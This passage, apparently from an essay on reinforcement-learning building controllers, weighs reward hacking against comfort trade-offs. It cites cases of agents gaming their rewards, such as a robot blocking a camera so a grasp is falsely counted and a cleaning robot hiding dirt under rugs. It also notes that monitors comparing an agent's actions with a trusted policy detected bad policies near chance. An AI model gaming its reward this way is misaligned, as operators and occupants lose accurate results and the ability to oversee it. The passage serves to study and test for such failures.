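Catalogues of reward hacking are a poor guide to how often it happens in buildings. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour that emerged while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out staged tests. A bad reward that left an office two degrees too cold would probably be omitted, because the result would not surprise anyone. Their paper mentions the BCOOLER work as a success in optimising data centres, although the trials took place at chiller plants serving other commercial buildings.

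The catalogued agents often had more freedom than an HVAC controller. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that positioned itself between a camera and an object, so the reward model wrongly counted the object as grasped. An HVAC agent could do something similar by cooling the thermostat instead of the room, but only if the thermostat were badly placed and the agent controlled the airflow around it.

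Osei points out that most evidence of specification gaming is observational. Researchers notice a strange result and work backwards to the cause. This works well for a boat going in circles but less well for a building, where bad weather, a broken valve and a bad reward can all produce the same cold room.

### Training the agent harder

On current evidence, the trade-off view fits most comfort breaches in real buildings, including those caused by poor learning. The clearest case for the reward-hacking view is the Texas A&M agent that turned its fan down, but that happened in simulation.

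Researchers could test the two views by keeping the written reward fixed and training a series of increasingly capable agents, with larger networks, longer training and finer controls. They would score each agent on the written reward and on separate measures of what people want, such as occupants' ratings, humidity and energy use for the whole building. If poor learning is the problem, the reward and the separate measures should both improve as the agents become more capable. If the reward keeps rising while the separate measures get worse, the agents are exploiting the reward.

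The owner and occupants would need to agree beforehand how much discomfort they would accept for each euro saved. Otherwise, people could later defend any cold room as a trade-off the owner wanted.

Engineers can run an easier check before training begins. Osei wrote two policies by hand for the simulated cleaning robot, one that covered dirt with rugs and one that carried it to the bin. Over 20 layouts, they averaged almost the same sensor score, 24.0 and 23.9, but their true scores were 0 and 3.6. An HVAC engineer could write one policy that closes the fresh-air damper and another that lets the building cool just before a test ends. If either scores higher than a sensible policy in simulation, the reward favours bad behaviour that a capable agent could learn.

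Monitoring the agent's actions is less reliable. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector performed near or below chance on at least one task. In a building, the old controller could serve as the trusted policy, but a good new controller would also act differently from it. An unusual action therefore justifies checking conditions in the rooms but doesn't prove hacking.
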